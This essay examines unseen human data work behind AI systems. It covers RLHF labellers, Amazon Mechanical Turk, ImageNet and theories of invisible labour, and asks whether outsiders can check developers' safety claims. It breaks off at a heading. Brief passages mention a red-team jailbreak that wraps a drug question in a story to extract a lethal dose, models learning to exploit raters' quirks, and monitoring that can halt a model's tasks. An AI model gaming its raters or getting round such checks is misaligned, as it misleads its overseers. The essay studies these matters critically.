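# Hidden human labour in "automated" AI systems, and what it means for judging safety claims

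## Where people work in AI systems, and what safety assessments are

AI systems that answer questions, recognise images or filter abuse depend on a large amount of paid human work, which researchers call data work. People gather and label the data a system learns from, judge its output, and sometimes take over when the software fails. Some do microtasks, which take seconds or minutes and pay by the piece, through online platforms. The best known of these is Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. Other data workers do shifts in the offices of outsourcing firms. Professionals have recently joined them. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour to attorneys who will teach and grade models.

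Little of this shows in the finished product. In *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from GIZ, Germany's state-owned development agency, researchers at the Aapti Institute write that firms often treat the workers as an interchangeable computing resource. The workers' judgements also supply part of the evidence that developers offer about how dangerous a model is.

### The people behind one answer

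Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two common painkillers are safe to take together. The chatbot warns against it and suggests asking a pharmacist.

The model behind the chatbot first learned the general patterns of language from an enormous body of text. Even then, workers collect and clean the material. *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the campaign group Privacy International, says that most labelling happens in the next two stages: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a score for each.

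*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used human contractors to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company, choosing people who did well on a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts, ranked the model's outputs for a set of about 33,000, and then graded the finished model.

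The work has since become more specialised. A program can test whether computer code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write down what a good one looks like. In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a writer under the pseudonym Katya describes such a job at the data company Mercor. She joined several hundred people who invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and drew up detailed criteria for judging any answer. One task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company and its vendors also create training data, some of it with "experienced professionals".

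Before release, other people, called red-teamers, attack the model. One might put the painkiller question inside a short story to get the model to state a lethal dose. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) also counts this as data work, as part of checking outputs.

People also grade safety tests, so a published rate of harmful answers depends on the wording of the questions they are asked as well as on the model. OpenAI at first asked InstructGPT's labellers to mark whether an output was "potentially harmful". It dropped that question because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the text, and asked narrower ones instead, such as whether an output gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected group.

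An assessment's result also depends on who does the rating. The contractors whose judgements trained InstructGPT also scored it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had called that arrangement "perilous" in an earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), because training rewards a model for exploiting its raters' quirks. To address this, Ouyang and colleagues hired separate labellers who had produced no training data, and these labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But they came from the same vendors, so the check was fairly weak.

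In some products, people also work while the system runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring of the company's internal use of the model that alerts people who can stop a task. But probably nobody looked at the painkiller answer before it reached the screen. Software also now does some of the earlier jobs. OpenAI generates some training data with its own models, and uses both automated and human red-teamers to attack new models. A developer's statement that it "tested" a model therefore doesn't show whether people, programs or both did the testing.

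### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful or harmless answer. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains, developers use people's preferences as a stand-in. The method that gives the book its title, RLHF for short, has four steps in the simple version that Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out:

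1. People rank outputs. The model writes several answers to the same prompt and a labeller puts them in order; InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine at a time. Ziegler and colleagues had found that people struggle to give consistent marks on an absolute scale, and that comparisons work almost as well.
2. The developer combines the rankings, for instance by majority vote, wherever several people have judged the same outputs. Often there is little to combine. Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5 per cent of their queries to more than one labeller, although even the researchers agreed with one another on just 60 per cent or so of four-way choices.
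3. The developer fits a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answer the labellers would prefer and can give a score to any new answer.
4. The developer trains the chatbot against the reward model. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the chatbot from drifting far from its starting point, because the scores become unreliable for text unlike anything the labellers rated.

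The last step needs no human labelling. For InstructGPT, OpenAI ran it on about 31,000 prompts, so the preferences of about 40 contractors shaped answers that none of them saw. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers.

Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the reward model and train directly on preferences, but somebody still has to supply them. New preferences are also needed as training proceeds, because feedback is most useful on the outputs of the model being trained. In some of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, training paused whenever labels ran short, and the researchers sent requests early enough to keep at least 1,000 in the labellers' queue.

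Developers have to choose which labellers to recruit, what to tell them, how to check their work and what to do when they disagree. Coyne finds that technical reports often explain these choices only partly or not at all. What an outsider needs to know depends on the labellers' role. If the developer wants them to apply its own policy to new cases, the instructions matter most. If it relies on them to judge a matter of fact, such as whether two drugs interact, their qualifications matter. If they are meant to represent the public, the developer has to show that they resemble it.

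### From developer to worker

AI developers outsource most large-scale labelling through one or more intermediaries. Platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Appen treat workers as independent contractors and use software to assign and check tasks. Outsourcing firms such as Sama, which operates in Kenya and Uganda, put workers in offices under human supervisors, mostly on short contracts. Some arrangements combine the two models. For example, GIZ reports that Microsoft runs its own task platform but recruits workers through outside vendors. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), most data workers enter the field through the global microtask platforms.

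*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) traces 17 large firms across 43 of Africa's 55 countries, with clients mostly in North America and Europe. The researchers built the map from desk research and from what members of a content moderators' union knew from their own jobs. They had to rely on these sources, which suggests that the industry publishes little.

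A worker at the far end of such a chain may not know whose model the work serves. Katya's managers spoke only of "the client". Privacy International recounts an investigation by The Verge which found that Kenyan labellers on the platform Remotasks did not know it belonged to Scale AI. Their projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst". Non-disclosure agreements discourage workers from sharing what they know with each other. Participants in GIZ's consultation on Africa stressed that layers of subcontracting make it hard for workers to identify who is responsible for their wages. The tasks also reveal little about the buyer, since drawing boxes around objects in a photograph looks much the same whether the buyer makes cars or weapons.

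A developer may have good reasons for secrecy, since rivals could learn from a labelling project what the next model is meant to do. But a worker who does not know the client cannot confirm or dispute what that client later publishes. A developer can also know little about its labellers, though this is partly its own decision. In 2019 OpenAI's researchers sent Scale AI instructions and about 100 worked examples, and received the labellers' choices in return. For InstructGPT, they also answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room.

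### System cards and safety assessments

A safety assessment is an organised judgement of how dangerous a system is and how well its safeguards work. Developers publish much of their safety assessments in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, harmful requests and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends). Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and used outside evaluators for others. On alignment, it judged the risk of catastrophic harm to be "low rather than very low". This is an example of a safety claim, a statement, presented with evidence, that a risk is low or a system's behaviour is acceptable.

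Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, explains how the company arrives at such statements. Staff test several versions of the model during training and compare the results with danger thresholds set in advance. They use automated tests, "uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, attacks by outside experts, and outside assessments. People therefore contribute to the evidence as test subjects and attackers, and as graders where software does not do the grading. Staff may skip the most laborious of these methods for models that do not advance the frontier. A system card covers a single release, while a separate Risk Report covers all of the company's models.

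Other developers' documents differ in what they include. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared 100 model cards and reports that technical categories appear in more than 90 per cent, and safety-critical ones often in fewer than half. Developers also revise these documents after publication. OpenAI revised its GPT-6 Astra card several times in its first month, once to correct health-test scores from a faulty set-up.

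Anyone can read a system card, and some people review them closely. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is one in a long series of such reviews. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes public documents from the private periodic reports that new rules in California, New York and the European Union require, so regulators may have details that a system card leaves out.

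### False claim, omission and abstraction

Work can go unseen in three ways, and each calls for different evidence.

A company makes a false claim if it denies using human labour that it does use. For example, the maker of an expenses app might advertise that no human ever sees a customer's receipts, while contractors type in the totals from every blurred photograph. To show that the claim is false, an investigator needs the company's statement and proof of what happened at the time, such as payroll records, internal messages or testimony.

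A developer's account contains an omission when it leaves out human work. For example, a developer could publish 150 pages of true statements about a chatbot's filters and test scores without mentioning the 300 people who wrote the answers it learned from. To establish an omission, an investigator has to show that the work took place and that the developer did not mention it, which means reading everything the developer published. OpenAI, for instance, does not mention labellers in the short training section of its GPT-6 Astra card, but it does mention vendors and professionals in its separate summary of training content.

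Abstraction presents human work as a machine function. A programmer at an insurance firm might send a photograph to an online service named "detect damage" and get back the word "yes" forty seconds later, because a person looked at the picture. The service may disclose this in its manual. The interface's design is the evidence of abstraction, but a claim that it misled anyone also needs evidence of what users believed. Ziegler and colleagues describe a real example from early RLHF, a Scale AI interface that accepts a prompt with four candidate texts and returns a number from 0 to 3. They state plainly that people made the choices, and those people look like a function only in the code.

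### Fair treatment and checkable claims

Whether data workers get decent pay, security and protection from harm is a separate question from whether an outsider can check a developer's safety claims, though writers on data work often conflate the two. Katya liked her work at Mercor and thought the pay was good, but she could not have told anyone whose model she was training. Conversely, a developer could publish every instruction it gave its labellers and still pay them very little.

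The treatment of workers can be connected to the reliability of safety claims. A non-disclosure agreement can keep workers from raising doubts about test results as well as from complaining about wages. Labellers who have only a few seconds per item may also judge badly, though this would have to be measured. But evidence that workers were treated badly does not by itself show that a safety claim is unreliable, and a claim may still be impossible to check when they were treated well.

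Do AI developers hide the people who provide human feedback when they publish accounts of their systems, as happened with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk? If so, does this make it harder for outsiders to check the developers' safety claims?

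## The historical record: Amazon Mechanical Turk and its workers

Amazon Mechanical Turk is named after a hoax, a chess-playing machine that the Hungarian inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1770. A life-sized wooden figure in Turkish dress sat at a cabinet with a chessboard on top. Kempelen would open the cabinet to show spectators clockwork that was only for display. A human player sat in a chamber under the board and controlled the figure by candlelight, according to Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People*. The machine toured Europe and the United States for years, and many people guessed roughly how it worked. Edgar Allan Poe wrote an article about it.

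Amazon's staff explained the name openly. Jeff Barr, who promoted the company's web services to programmers, told the story in a conference talk in May 2006. Charman-Anderson's (2006) notes from the audience, *Xtech 2006*, record that he described a "chessmaster contortionist" inside the old machine and then turned to the people who power the new one. He and Luis Felipe Cabrera, a vice president at Amazon Web Services, also made the comparison that year in *ACM Queue*, a magazine for programmers. They wrote that the service, like its namesake, "presents a mechanical front to conceal, or abstract, the human processing power" inside (Barr and Cabrera, 2006).

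Programmers routinely abstract by hiding details that the user of a component doesn't need. Concealing is different because it means hiding something from somebody who would want to know.

### From patent to product

The idea for Mechanical Turk came from a problem on Amazon's own site, where tens of thousands of duplicate product pages had built up, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited*. Engineers tried to write software to remove them, gave up and called the task "insurmountable". A person can spot a duplicate at a glance, but Amazon would have needed a very large number of people. Venky Harinarayan, a manager, proposed dividing the work into small pieces and sending them to people over the internet.

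The US patent office granted patent 7,197,459, *Hybrid machine/human computing arrangement*, on 27 March 2007, from an application filed in October 2001. The patent describes a "task server" that breaks a problem into subtasks anyone could do without training, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A second machine, the "Junta server", finds suitable people, sends them the subtasks, compares their answers and returns a single result. The requester can set conditions. In one example, the task server requests at least ten French speakers, each with a record of at least 90 per cent accuracy.

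The patent describes several ways to choose the right answer. The server can take the most common one, give more weight to people who have been right before, or wait until a set number of people agree. The first claim covers a version in which the system checks how well people did on earlier subtasks before giving them a speech recognition subtask.

The patent borrows its vocabulary from hardware. It uses "node" for both a person with a computer and a computer working alone, and the requesting program gets the same sort of result from either. The server calculates a "power rating" from the number of nodes, their abilities and their past accuracy, and the patent compares this rating to a processor's clock speed. Patents often use functional language, so the wording is little evidence of what Amazon's managers thought of the workers. It does show that interchangeable, measurable workers were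 part of the design four years before the launch. The patent's title also includes the word "human", which suggests that the use of people was not meant to be secret.

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk to outsiders on 2 November 2005. Amazon Web Services' *Announcing Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2005) notes that people usually ask computers to do things, and asks what would happen if a program could ask a person. It offers programmers a way "to integrate Artificial Artificial Intelligence directly into their processing". Within two days the site was so busy that it clogged up, according to a newspaper report reprinted as SNS's *Mechanical Turk offers a new kind of outsourcing* (2005).

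Requesters could reach the workers through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program uses to get something from another. Amazon compared the exchange to a "remote procedure call", in which a program sends a request to another computer and waits for the result, without dealing with how that computer produces it. Anand (2005), in *Amazon Mechanical Turk*, copied Amazon's description onto his blog a week after the launch and commented that Amazon had written "an API that invokes humans".

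Peter Cohen, who directed the software, made the same point in the SNS reprint. He said that a person's input "looks like another piece of software" to a program, but immediately added that a human being was behind it. His remark therefore disclosed the human labour behind the abstraction.

### One task, from request to payment

Barr and Cabrera illustrate the system with the question "Is there a dog in this picture?" Amazon calls a unit of work like this a HIT, or human intelligence task. It goes through six stages:

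1. The requester designs the task. This means writing the question, choosing the form of the answer (a button, a menu, a text box) and setting a price of 1 cent or more. The requester can also demand a qualification, such as a test of French. For the dog picture, the requester asks for answers from five different workers.
2. The requester deposits enough money to pay for all the work, plus 10 per cent for Amazon.
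3. The requester's program loads the tasks through the API and receives an identifier for each.
4. Workers browse the site, pick tasks they qualify for and send in answers. The system never gives the same task to the same worker twice.
5. The requester's program keeps checking for tasks that have all their answers, and collects them. If at least three of the five workers agree about the dog, the requester can treat their answer as correct.
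6. The requester approves the answers, and Amazon releases the money.

Mechanical Turk workers were paid small sums. Slides by Barr (2006) list an art project called The Sheep Market among the platform's successes. It bought 10,000 drawings of sheep at 2 cents each. The total was $220, which matches $200 for the workers and $20 for Amazon.

Voting is meant to catch careless workers, and Barr and Cabrera add that a failure to agree often means the question was ambiguous. But five people answering yes or no will always produce a majority. A program that stores only the winning answer records a three-to-two split and a unanimous vote in the same way, so anyone who later uses the label can't tell a clear photograph from a doubtful one. The individual answers exist at stage 5, and the requester decides whether to keep a record of the disagreement.

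The vote could also decide who got paid. The SNS reprint explains that a company could choose to accept only the answers that matched the majority, and that a worker received nothing until the company accepted the result. A careful worker who saw a dog that three others had missed could lose the fee. The advance deposit was weak protection against requesters who would take work without paying, although Barr and Cabrera present it as a safeguard. Irani reports in *From Crowd Labor to Cloud Labor* that requesters could reject work as they pleased and still own it.

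### What the requester sees of the worker

For each worker, a requester sees an identification code and some statistics. Irani, an informatics researcher who had helped build a tool for the workers, describes how large requesters used this information. Amazon supplied each worker's approval rate, the share of past work that requesters had accepted. Many companies found this too crude and kept their own databases of each worker's location and past performance. They also mixed questions whose answers they already knew into their tasks. One requester posted a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind and found that it predicted accuracy slightly better than the approval rate did. Workers who fell below a company's threshold never saw its tasks.

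Requesters and workers rarely talked to each other. Dahn Tamir, a large-scale requester, told Irani that reading a worker's email cost more than the worker had earned. Workers could complain about a rejection through a web form, but requesters usually didn't answer. One founder said the firm kept the complaints anyway, because they showed how well its software was managing people.

Workers could see much less about requesters. Barr and Cabrera mention that Amazon kept similar statistics on requesters but did not share them outside the company.

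Amazon had a plausible argument for showing requesters so little about workers. Sharon Chiarella, the vice president in charge of Mechanical Turk, said in 2009 that minimal contact kept requesters from discriminating by race or gender. But the same design leaves requesters unable to say much about whose judgements they have bought. They don't need to know a worker's background to trust the answer about the dog, but that background may explain the answer when the question is whether a joke is offensive.

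The journalist Jon Udell experienced Mechanical Turk transcription as both a customer and a worker. CastingWords, a company that used the platform to transcribe podcasts, turned 620 minutes of his recordings into text in six days for $260. In *A Labor Day meditation on the future of work* (Udell, 2015), he recalls noticing that some transcribers had a better feel for his material than others. He wanted to give those transcribers more of it, but although he knew people were doing the work, he had no way to find out who they were. He also signed up as a worker and transcribed a six-minute segment for $1.02, subject to checks that were also tasks on the platform. He complained that he had no context and no sense of a finished product.

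### What Bezos said

Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, presented Mechanical Turk at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 27 September 2006, almost eleven months after it opened. Later writers sometimes treat the speech as the launch. O'Brien (2019) does so in *Ghosts in the machines*, and Irani writes that Bezos "announced" the platform there.

"You've heard of software-as-a-service," Bezos told the audience, in a line that both accounts quote; "well, this is human-as-a-service." Software-as-a-service means renting a program over the internet instead of buying a copy. Three other accounts of the speech leave the line out: AWS's *We Build Muck, So You Don’t Have To*, published the same day; Hines (2006), *Bezos Opens Web-Services Sharing for Profits*; and MERLOT's summary of the video, *Opening Keynote and Keynote Interview with Jeff Bezos*. Their omission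 is no reason to doubt the line, since all three are short and the recording that VideoLectures' *MIT World Series* (2006) lists runs for more than an hour.

The accounts agree that Bezos presented Mechanical Turk alongside two products that rent out machinery, one for storing data and one for running programs. In the words that MERLOT quotes, the service "makes it possible to encode human intelligence inside a software application". His example was Amazon's own duplicate pages, where votes from scattered internet users had replaced the work of an in-house team. Bezos told the audience openly that people did the work, but he offered them as one more thing a programmer could rent by the unit.

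Press interviews from that week add little. Udell filmed a twelve-minute interview with Bezos after the speech and pressed him hard on whether customers and good transcribers should be able to find each other. But *A conversation with Jeff Bezos about Amazon web services* (Udell, 2006) reports only Bezos's answer to a question about libraries, and Udell's 2015 essay is mostly about how pushy he had been in the interview.

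Scientific American and IEEE Spectrum both credit Bezos with the phrase "artificial artificial intelligence". He may well have used it, but it was the company's slogan from the first day. It appears in the launch announcement of November 2005, and Barr used it in his talk the following May. None of the three accounts of the MIT speech mentions Bezos saying it.

The phrase "artificial artificial intelligence" is a joke. Artificial intelligence is a machine doing what normally takes a person, so artificial artificial intelligence is a person standing in for that machine. The phrase implies that the machine can't do the job. It also describes the worker as an imitation of software, which fits the patent's references to nodes and power ratings.

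### ImageNet and the breakthrough of 2012

Workers on the platform soon supplied the answers that researchers used to measure AI. Researchers had traditionally asked experts for the "gold standard", the reference answers used to train and score a program. Mechanical Turk made it cheap to use the majority vote of strangers instead, which Irani calls a shift in AI research.

The best-known result is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues presented in 2009. It then held 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. The researchers gathered candidate pictures from internet search engines, which returned many wrong ones. They gave Mechanical Turk workers the candidates and a definition of the category, and asked which pictures contained the object. Several workers judged each picture, and the researchers collected more votes for harder categories, such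 as "Burmese cat", than for easier ones, such as "cat". In a sample of categories they checked, 99.7 per cent of the labels were right on average.

"ImageNet: A Large-Scale Hierarchical Image Database" (2009) names Mechanical Turk, describes the task and the voting, and calls the workers "users". The commonly cited number of workers comes from a 2015 talk in which Fei-Fei Li said that almost 50,000 workers in 167 countries had helped to sort and label nearly a billion candidate images.

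In 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the annual ImageNet contest. The right label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The result persuaded much of the field to take up such networks. Both error rates were measured against labels that people had approved, so Mechanical Turk workers contributed to the test as well as to the training data.

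The winners' paper states in one sentence that human labellers on Mechanical Turk labelled the images. Popular retellings tend to credit the network's design, the graphics processors it ran on and the size of the dataset. IEEE Spectrum describes the workers' role in machine learning as "often overlooked", and for ImageNet it was overlooked mainly in the retellings. Both scientific papers mention the workers, but neither gives readers a way to ask them how they understood a label such as "Burmese cat".

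### Concealment or open secret

One reading of this history, given by IEEE Spectrum, is that Amazon designed the platform "to make human labor invisible". Barr and Cabrera's word "conceal" supports this reading, as does the use of codes in place of workers' names. The Society Pages, a sociology website, adds that the low prices and the distance may encourage businesses to forget that people are doing the tasks.

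Elizabeth Stephens, a cultural historian at the University of Queensland, calls Amazon Mechanical Turk a sort of "open technological hoax". Audiences of the chess machine it is named after widely assumed that somebody was inside and admired the trick anyway, and she argues that Amazon's service works in a similarly open way. She says the open secret is itself a misdirection, because it draws attention away from how much labour there is and the conditions in which people do it.

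The documents favour Stephens on the mere existence of the workers, which Amazon disclosed in its launch announcement, in interviews, in a programmers' magazine and in the name of the product. Outsiders understood at once. On his blog Rough Type, the writer Nicholas Carr called the service "creepily brilliant" and described it as a way of embedding human beings in software code. Batchelder, in *Amazon mechanical turk*, likened it to the reverse of SETI@home, a project that spread difficult calculations across many home computers. Rushkoff, in *Outsourced Boredom*, told magazine readers that the "cheekily named" platform paid pennies per piece. None of these documents contains a false claim about who did the work, and anyone who read one would have known that Amazon had not built a machine that recognised dogs.

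But Amazon's disclosures were addressed to programmers and the press, and the API did nothing to inform the people who used the programmers' products. CastingWords' customer happened to know how his transcripts were made. Another company could send its customers' documents through the same interface and advertise the result as software. Amazon's openness would not have helped those customers unless they knew which supplier the company used. A requester could thus turn an abstraction that Amazon had presented honestly into a false claim to its own customers.

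The second half of Stephens's argument is harder to test, because it concerns what Amazon left out. AWS's account of the MIT speech gives figures for active customer accounts (59 million), seller accounts (1.08 million), warehouse space (10.2 million square feet) and registered developers (more than 200,000), but not for workers on Mechanical Turk. Barr and Cabrera, who list prices, fees and every stage of a task, describe the workforce only as worldwide and "Internet-scale", and do not say what anyone earned in an hour. These omissions match the pattern Stephens describes, but they don't prove that Amazon meant to distract anyone, since a company may have ordinary commercial reasons not to publish a headcount for a new service. Whatever the motive, a reader of these documents would have learned almost nothing about the workers, despite the detail on how the system handled them.

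The second half of the argument is more useful for judging an AI developer's account today. When a developer says that people rated a model's answers, readers learn that people were involved, but not how many there were, what instructions they had or how often they disagreed.

Mechanical Turk was still running in 2024, when Scientific American described it as a place where companies send piecemeal jobs such as labelling training data. OpenAI got its early human feedback from other suppliers, but the requests took the same form. Scale AI's interface returned people's choices as a number, much as Mechanical Turk had taken in a photograph and returned a "yes".

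## The theoretical argument: from hidden work to doubtful safety claims

Amazon openly told programmers that people did the work on Mechanical Turk, but popular accounts of AI's achievements usually left those workers out. Several years before the platform opened, sociologists already had a theory of how this happens.

### How work drops out of sight

Star and Strauss (1999) write in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that "no work is inherently either visible or invisible." People use signs such as sweat or a finished object to infer that somebody is working, and the setting determines which signs they count. Star and Strauss describe three ways in which people overlook work or the worker. In domestic service, people see the work but overlook the worker. An employer may supervise the cleaning closely and then discuss private matters in front of the cleaner as if the room were empty. Nurses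 are visible on a ward, but much of what they do passes as general "care", and hospitals routinely threw away nursing records once the patient had gone home. Finally, both worker and work can go unseen when managers who never visit a workplace make decisions from its productivity figures, or when customers buy a product far from where somebody made it.

RLHF fits this last description closely, because a reward model's score condenses thousands of judgements into one number that doesn't show who made them. If Star and Strauss are right, the people who read the figures should know less about the labellers with each step that separates them. Researchers could test this by comparing what developers publish about labellers they hire directly with what they publish about those who work for a vendor.

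People can leave work out of their accounts without meaning to. *A Web on the Wind* (Nardi, 1998) reports the ethnographer Diana Forsythe's finding that AI researchers described their own work as programming and system design, and consistently left out the meetings it depended on. Nardi also reports Michael Muller's warning, from a study of telephone operators, that researchers who analyse routine tasks with standard methods get no hint that they have missed something. Readers of a system card have the same difficulty, since a list of test scores looks complete whether or not the developer has mentioned the graders.

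### Why programmers and investors might prefer it that way

Irani (2015), in *The cultural work of microwork*, adds a motive. To a requester, hiring people through Mechanical Turk's API feels like writing a program. The founders of some small start-ups had 60,000 workers to manage but could still think of themselves as engineers.

One of her examples is the blogger Stig Hammond, whose office relied on a program to sort incoming email. When it broke, he gave the job to Wamique, a rising member of the support staff, and felt bad about it. Colleagues nicknamed Wamique "the Human API". Hammond told this story in 2005 to explain the value of Mechanical Turk, which would send such work to people he would never have to meet.

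Companies also have a financial reason to present themselves as software businesses. At an industry panel that Irani describes, the head of a crowdsourcing start-up wondered aloud whether the company was a labour or a software business. An investor replied that he had been hoping for "a technology company and not a labor company", because software firms attract higher valuations. If Irani's account is right, we should expect companies to emphasise their software and play down their workers, most of all in front of investors.

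Her evidence comes from four years of conferences, interviews and conversations in the crowdsourcing business, and AI developers may have different incentives. A company that wants the public to trust its medical answers has good reason to mention the doctors who checked them. In an essay for The Society Pages, Affsprung draws on the historian Lorraine Daston, who argues that people stopped seeing calculation as a mark of intelligence once low-status clerks did it by rule, before mechanical calculators were widespread. If workers' status decides whether their work counts as thought, we should expect developers to be more willing to mention lawyers than pieceworkers. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, which mentions "experienced professionals", is consistent with this, but a single document is weak evidence.

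### Why automation keeps needing people

Ekbia and Nardi, two informatics researchers, coined "heteromation" for arrangements that put people at the margins of machines while still depending on them. According to an online summary of their paper *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, older automation was meant to keep people out of the system at nearly every point. Newer systems rely on people for critical tasks again, so those whom automation has driven out return on different terms. *From Form to Content* (Ekbia and Nardi, 2018) defines heteromation as a way of accumulating capital from masses of free or low-cost labour. Ekbia and Nardi would expect further automation to produce more cheap work around the machines.

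The idea is so broad that it is hard to refute. In the blog post *Automation and Heteromation*, Nardi and Ekbia (2017) apply it to Mechanical Turk, but also to supermarket self-checkouts, citizen science and restaurant reviews. In *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, Nemer and Sobral (2025) use it more narrowly, for the labelling, moderation and fact-checking behind current AI. Even there it fits only part of the workforce. An attorney who earns $400 an hour for grading a model works at the margins of a machine, but is not cheap labour.

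*Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Gray and the computer scientist Suri, draws on their team's interviews with more than 200 people over five years. One of its examples is an Uber driver who shaves off his beard. His morning selfie no longer matches the photograph on file, so the software suspends his account, and a woman in Hyderabad has a few seconds to compare the two pictures and let him work. By the book's figures, people made checks like this for about one in 100 American Uber pickups, or some 13,000 a day.

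They call this pattern the "paradox of automation's last mile". Engineers find a task that software can't do, pay people to do it, and use the results to train the software. Once the software can do the task, the engineers and workers move on to a harder one. The prediction that human work will shift towards whatever machines have not yet mastered has held up well so far. In 2019 a typical worker in the book was labelling pictures of couches, whereas professionals now write out what makes a good financial analysis. But the paradox does not predict how many people the work will need, and a developer could use fewer each year while still relying on them for tasks that software can't do.

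### Bainbridge's ironies

None of these theories was about safety, but *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which concerns power stations and cockpits, comes closest. It describes designers who regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. The designers automate what they can and leave the operator "to do the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These are an arbitrary collection of the hardest jobs, in particular watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

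Bainbridge gives several reasons to expect trouble:

- Skills decay without use, so an operator who has only been watching may be out of practice exactly when the plant is behaving strangely.
- Even a motivated person cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
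- An automatic controller can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until the problem is out of control.
- If a computer decides faster and on more information than a person can, the person cannot check the decisions one by one. All that remains is to judge whether they seem acceptable, and if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear what that verdict is worth.

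She predicts that the more advanced a system is, the more its human operator may matter, and that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply the idea to her own discipline, arguing that it can also make a problem worse. Its usual remedies include training, procedures and more automation.

Unlike plant operators, labellers practise their skills all day by judging answers, and they have no controls to take over. Bainbridge's points about vigilance apply better to the staff who wait for alerts from a developer's monitoring software. Her last point, however, does apply to labellers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists among the strong assumptions behind RLHF that raters can recognise good performance, and that assumption gets harder to satisfy as models become more capable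 than the people who rate them.

### An argument in four premises

Research on invisible labour has mostly been about workers. *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, a 2026 review of the field, asks outright what the purpose of studying such labour is, and *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) proposes looking at the value it produces for capital. Reaching a conclusion about safety claims takes a further argument:

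1. Microwork platforms hid their workers, and accounts of what AI could do left them out.
2. AI developers organise human feedback in a similar way.
3. Developers' public accounts leave the people out too.
4. What developers leave out bears on whether their safety claims are true, or on whether anyone can check them.

Therefore, outsiders cannot fully evaluate those claims.

The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. The history of Mechanical Turk gives a reason to suspect that premise 3 is true, but whether it is true depends on what developers publish, not on how frank Amazon was. The word "fully" also makes the conclusion rather easy to reach, since outsiders can fully evaluate very little. A more useful conclusion would be that the missing information could change how much a sensible reader should trust a particular claim.

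### Did the platforms hide anyone?

The obvious reply to premise 1 is that Amazon was open about the workers. Irani herself notes that early news articles often retold the story of the chess-playing hoax to explain the service.

But this openness was limited. Gray and Suri report that when Gray asked requesters about the people who did their tasks, the answers ranged from "I don't know" to "Why would I want to know that!?" Further along the chain, the Uber driver and his passenger did not know that a third person was involved. The premise is therefore much stronger for customers than for programmers. To decide a particular case, an investigator would need the company's advertising and some record of what its customers believed.

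### Does human feedback resemble microwork?

In slides that Microsoft (2016) published, Suri listed colleagues, recognition, advancement and the worker's identity as things a microwork API removes from a job, leaving the work and the pay. Human feedback work fits this description only partly. Labellers' choices reach the developer as numbers, often through a vendor and under a code name. But InstructGPT's contractors could question OpenAI's researchers directly, which is more contact than most Mechanical Turk workers had with a requester.

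A more serious objection is that software is taking over the work. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model (the evaluator) judges the answers of another (the generator) using a set of written principles called a constitution. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* describes this as replacing or supplementing human judgements. If the evaluator did all the work, premise 2 would soon be true only of older systems.

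The best answer is that people write the constitution, and somebody has to decide whether the evaluator applies it properly. *Ironies of Automation*, a later journal article on Bainbridge's paper of the same name, points out that taking operators out of a system does not remove human error. It may even concentrate it. A tired labeller who misreads one answer spoils one comparison, whereas a badly worded principle affects every answer the evaluator judges. This reply preserves the general point that human judgement still shapes the model, but it weakens the analogy, because the people who write a constitution are likely to be the developer's own staff, who have little in common with anonymous pieceworkers. Contracts, task interfaces and workers' testimony would show how closely the analogy fits the people who remain. Developers would have to reveal how much feedback still comes from people,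 and experiments would have to show how much that share matters.

### Do developers leave the people out?

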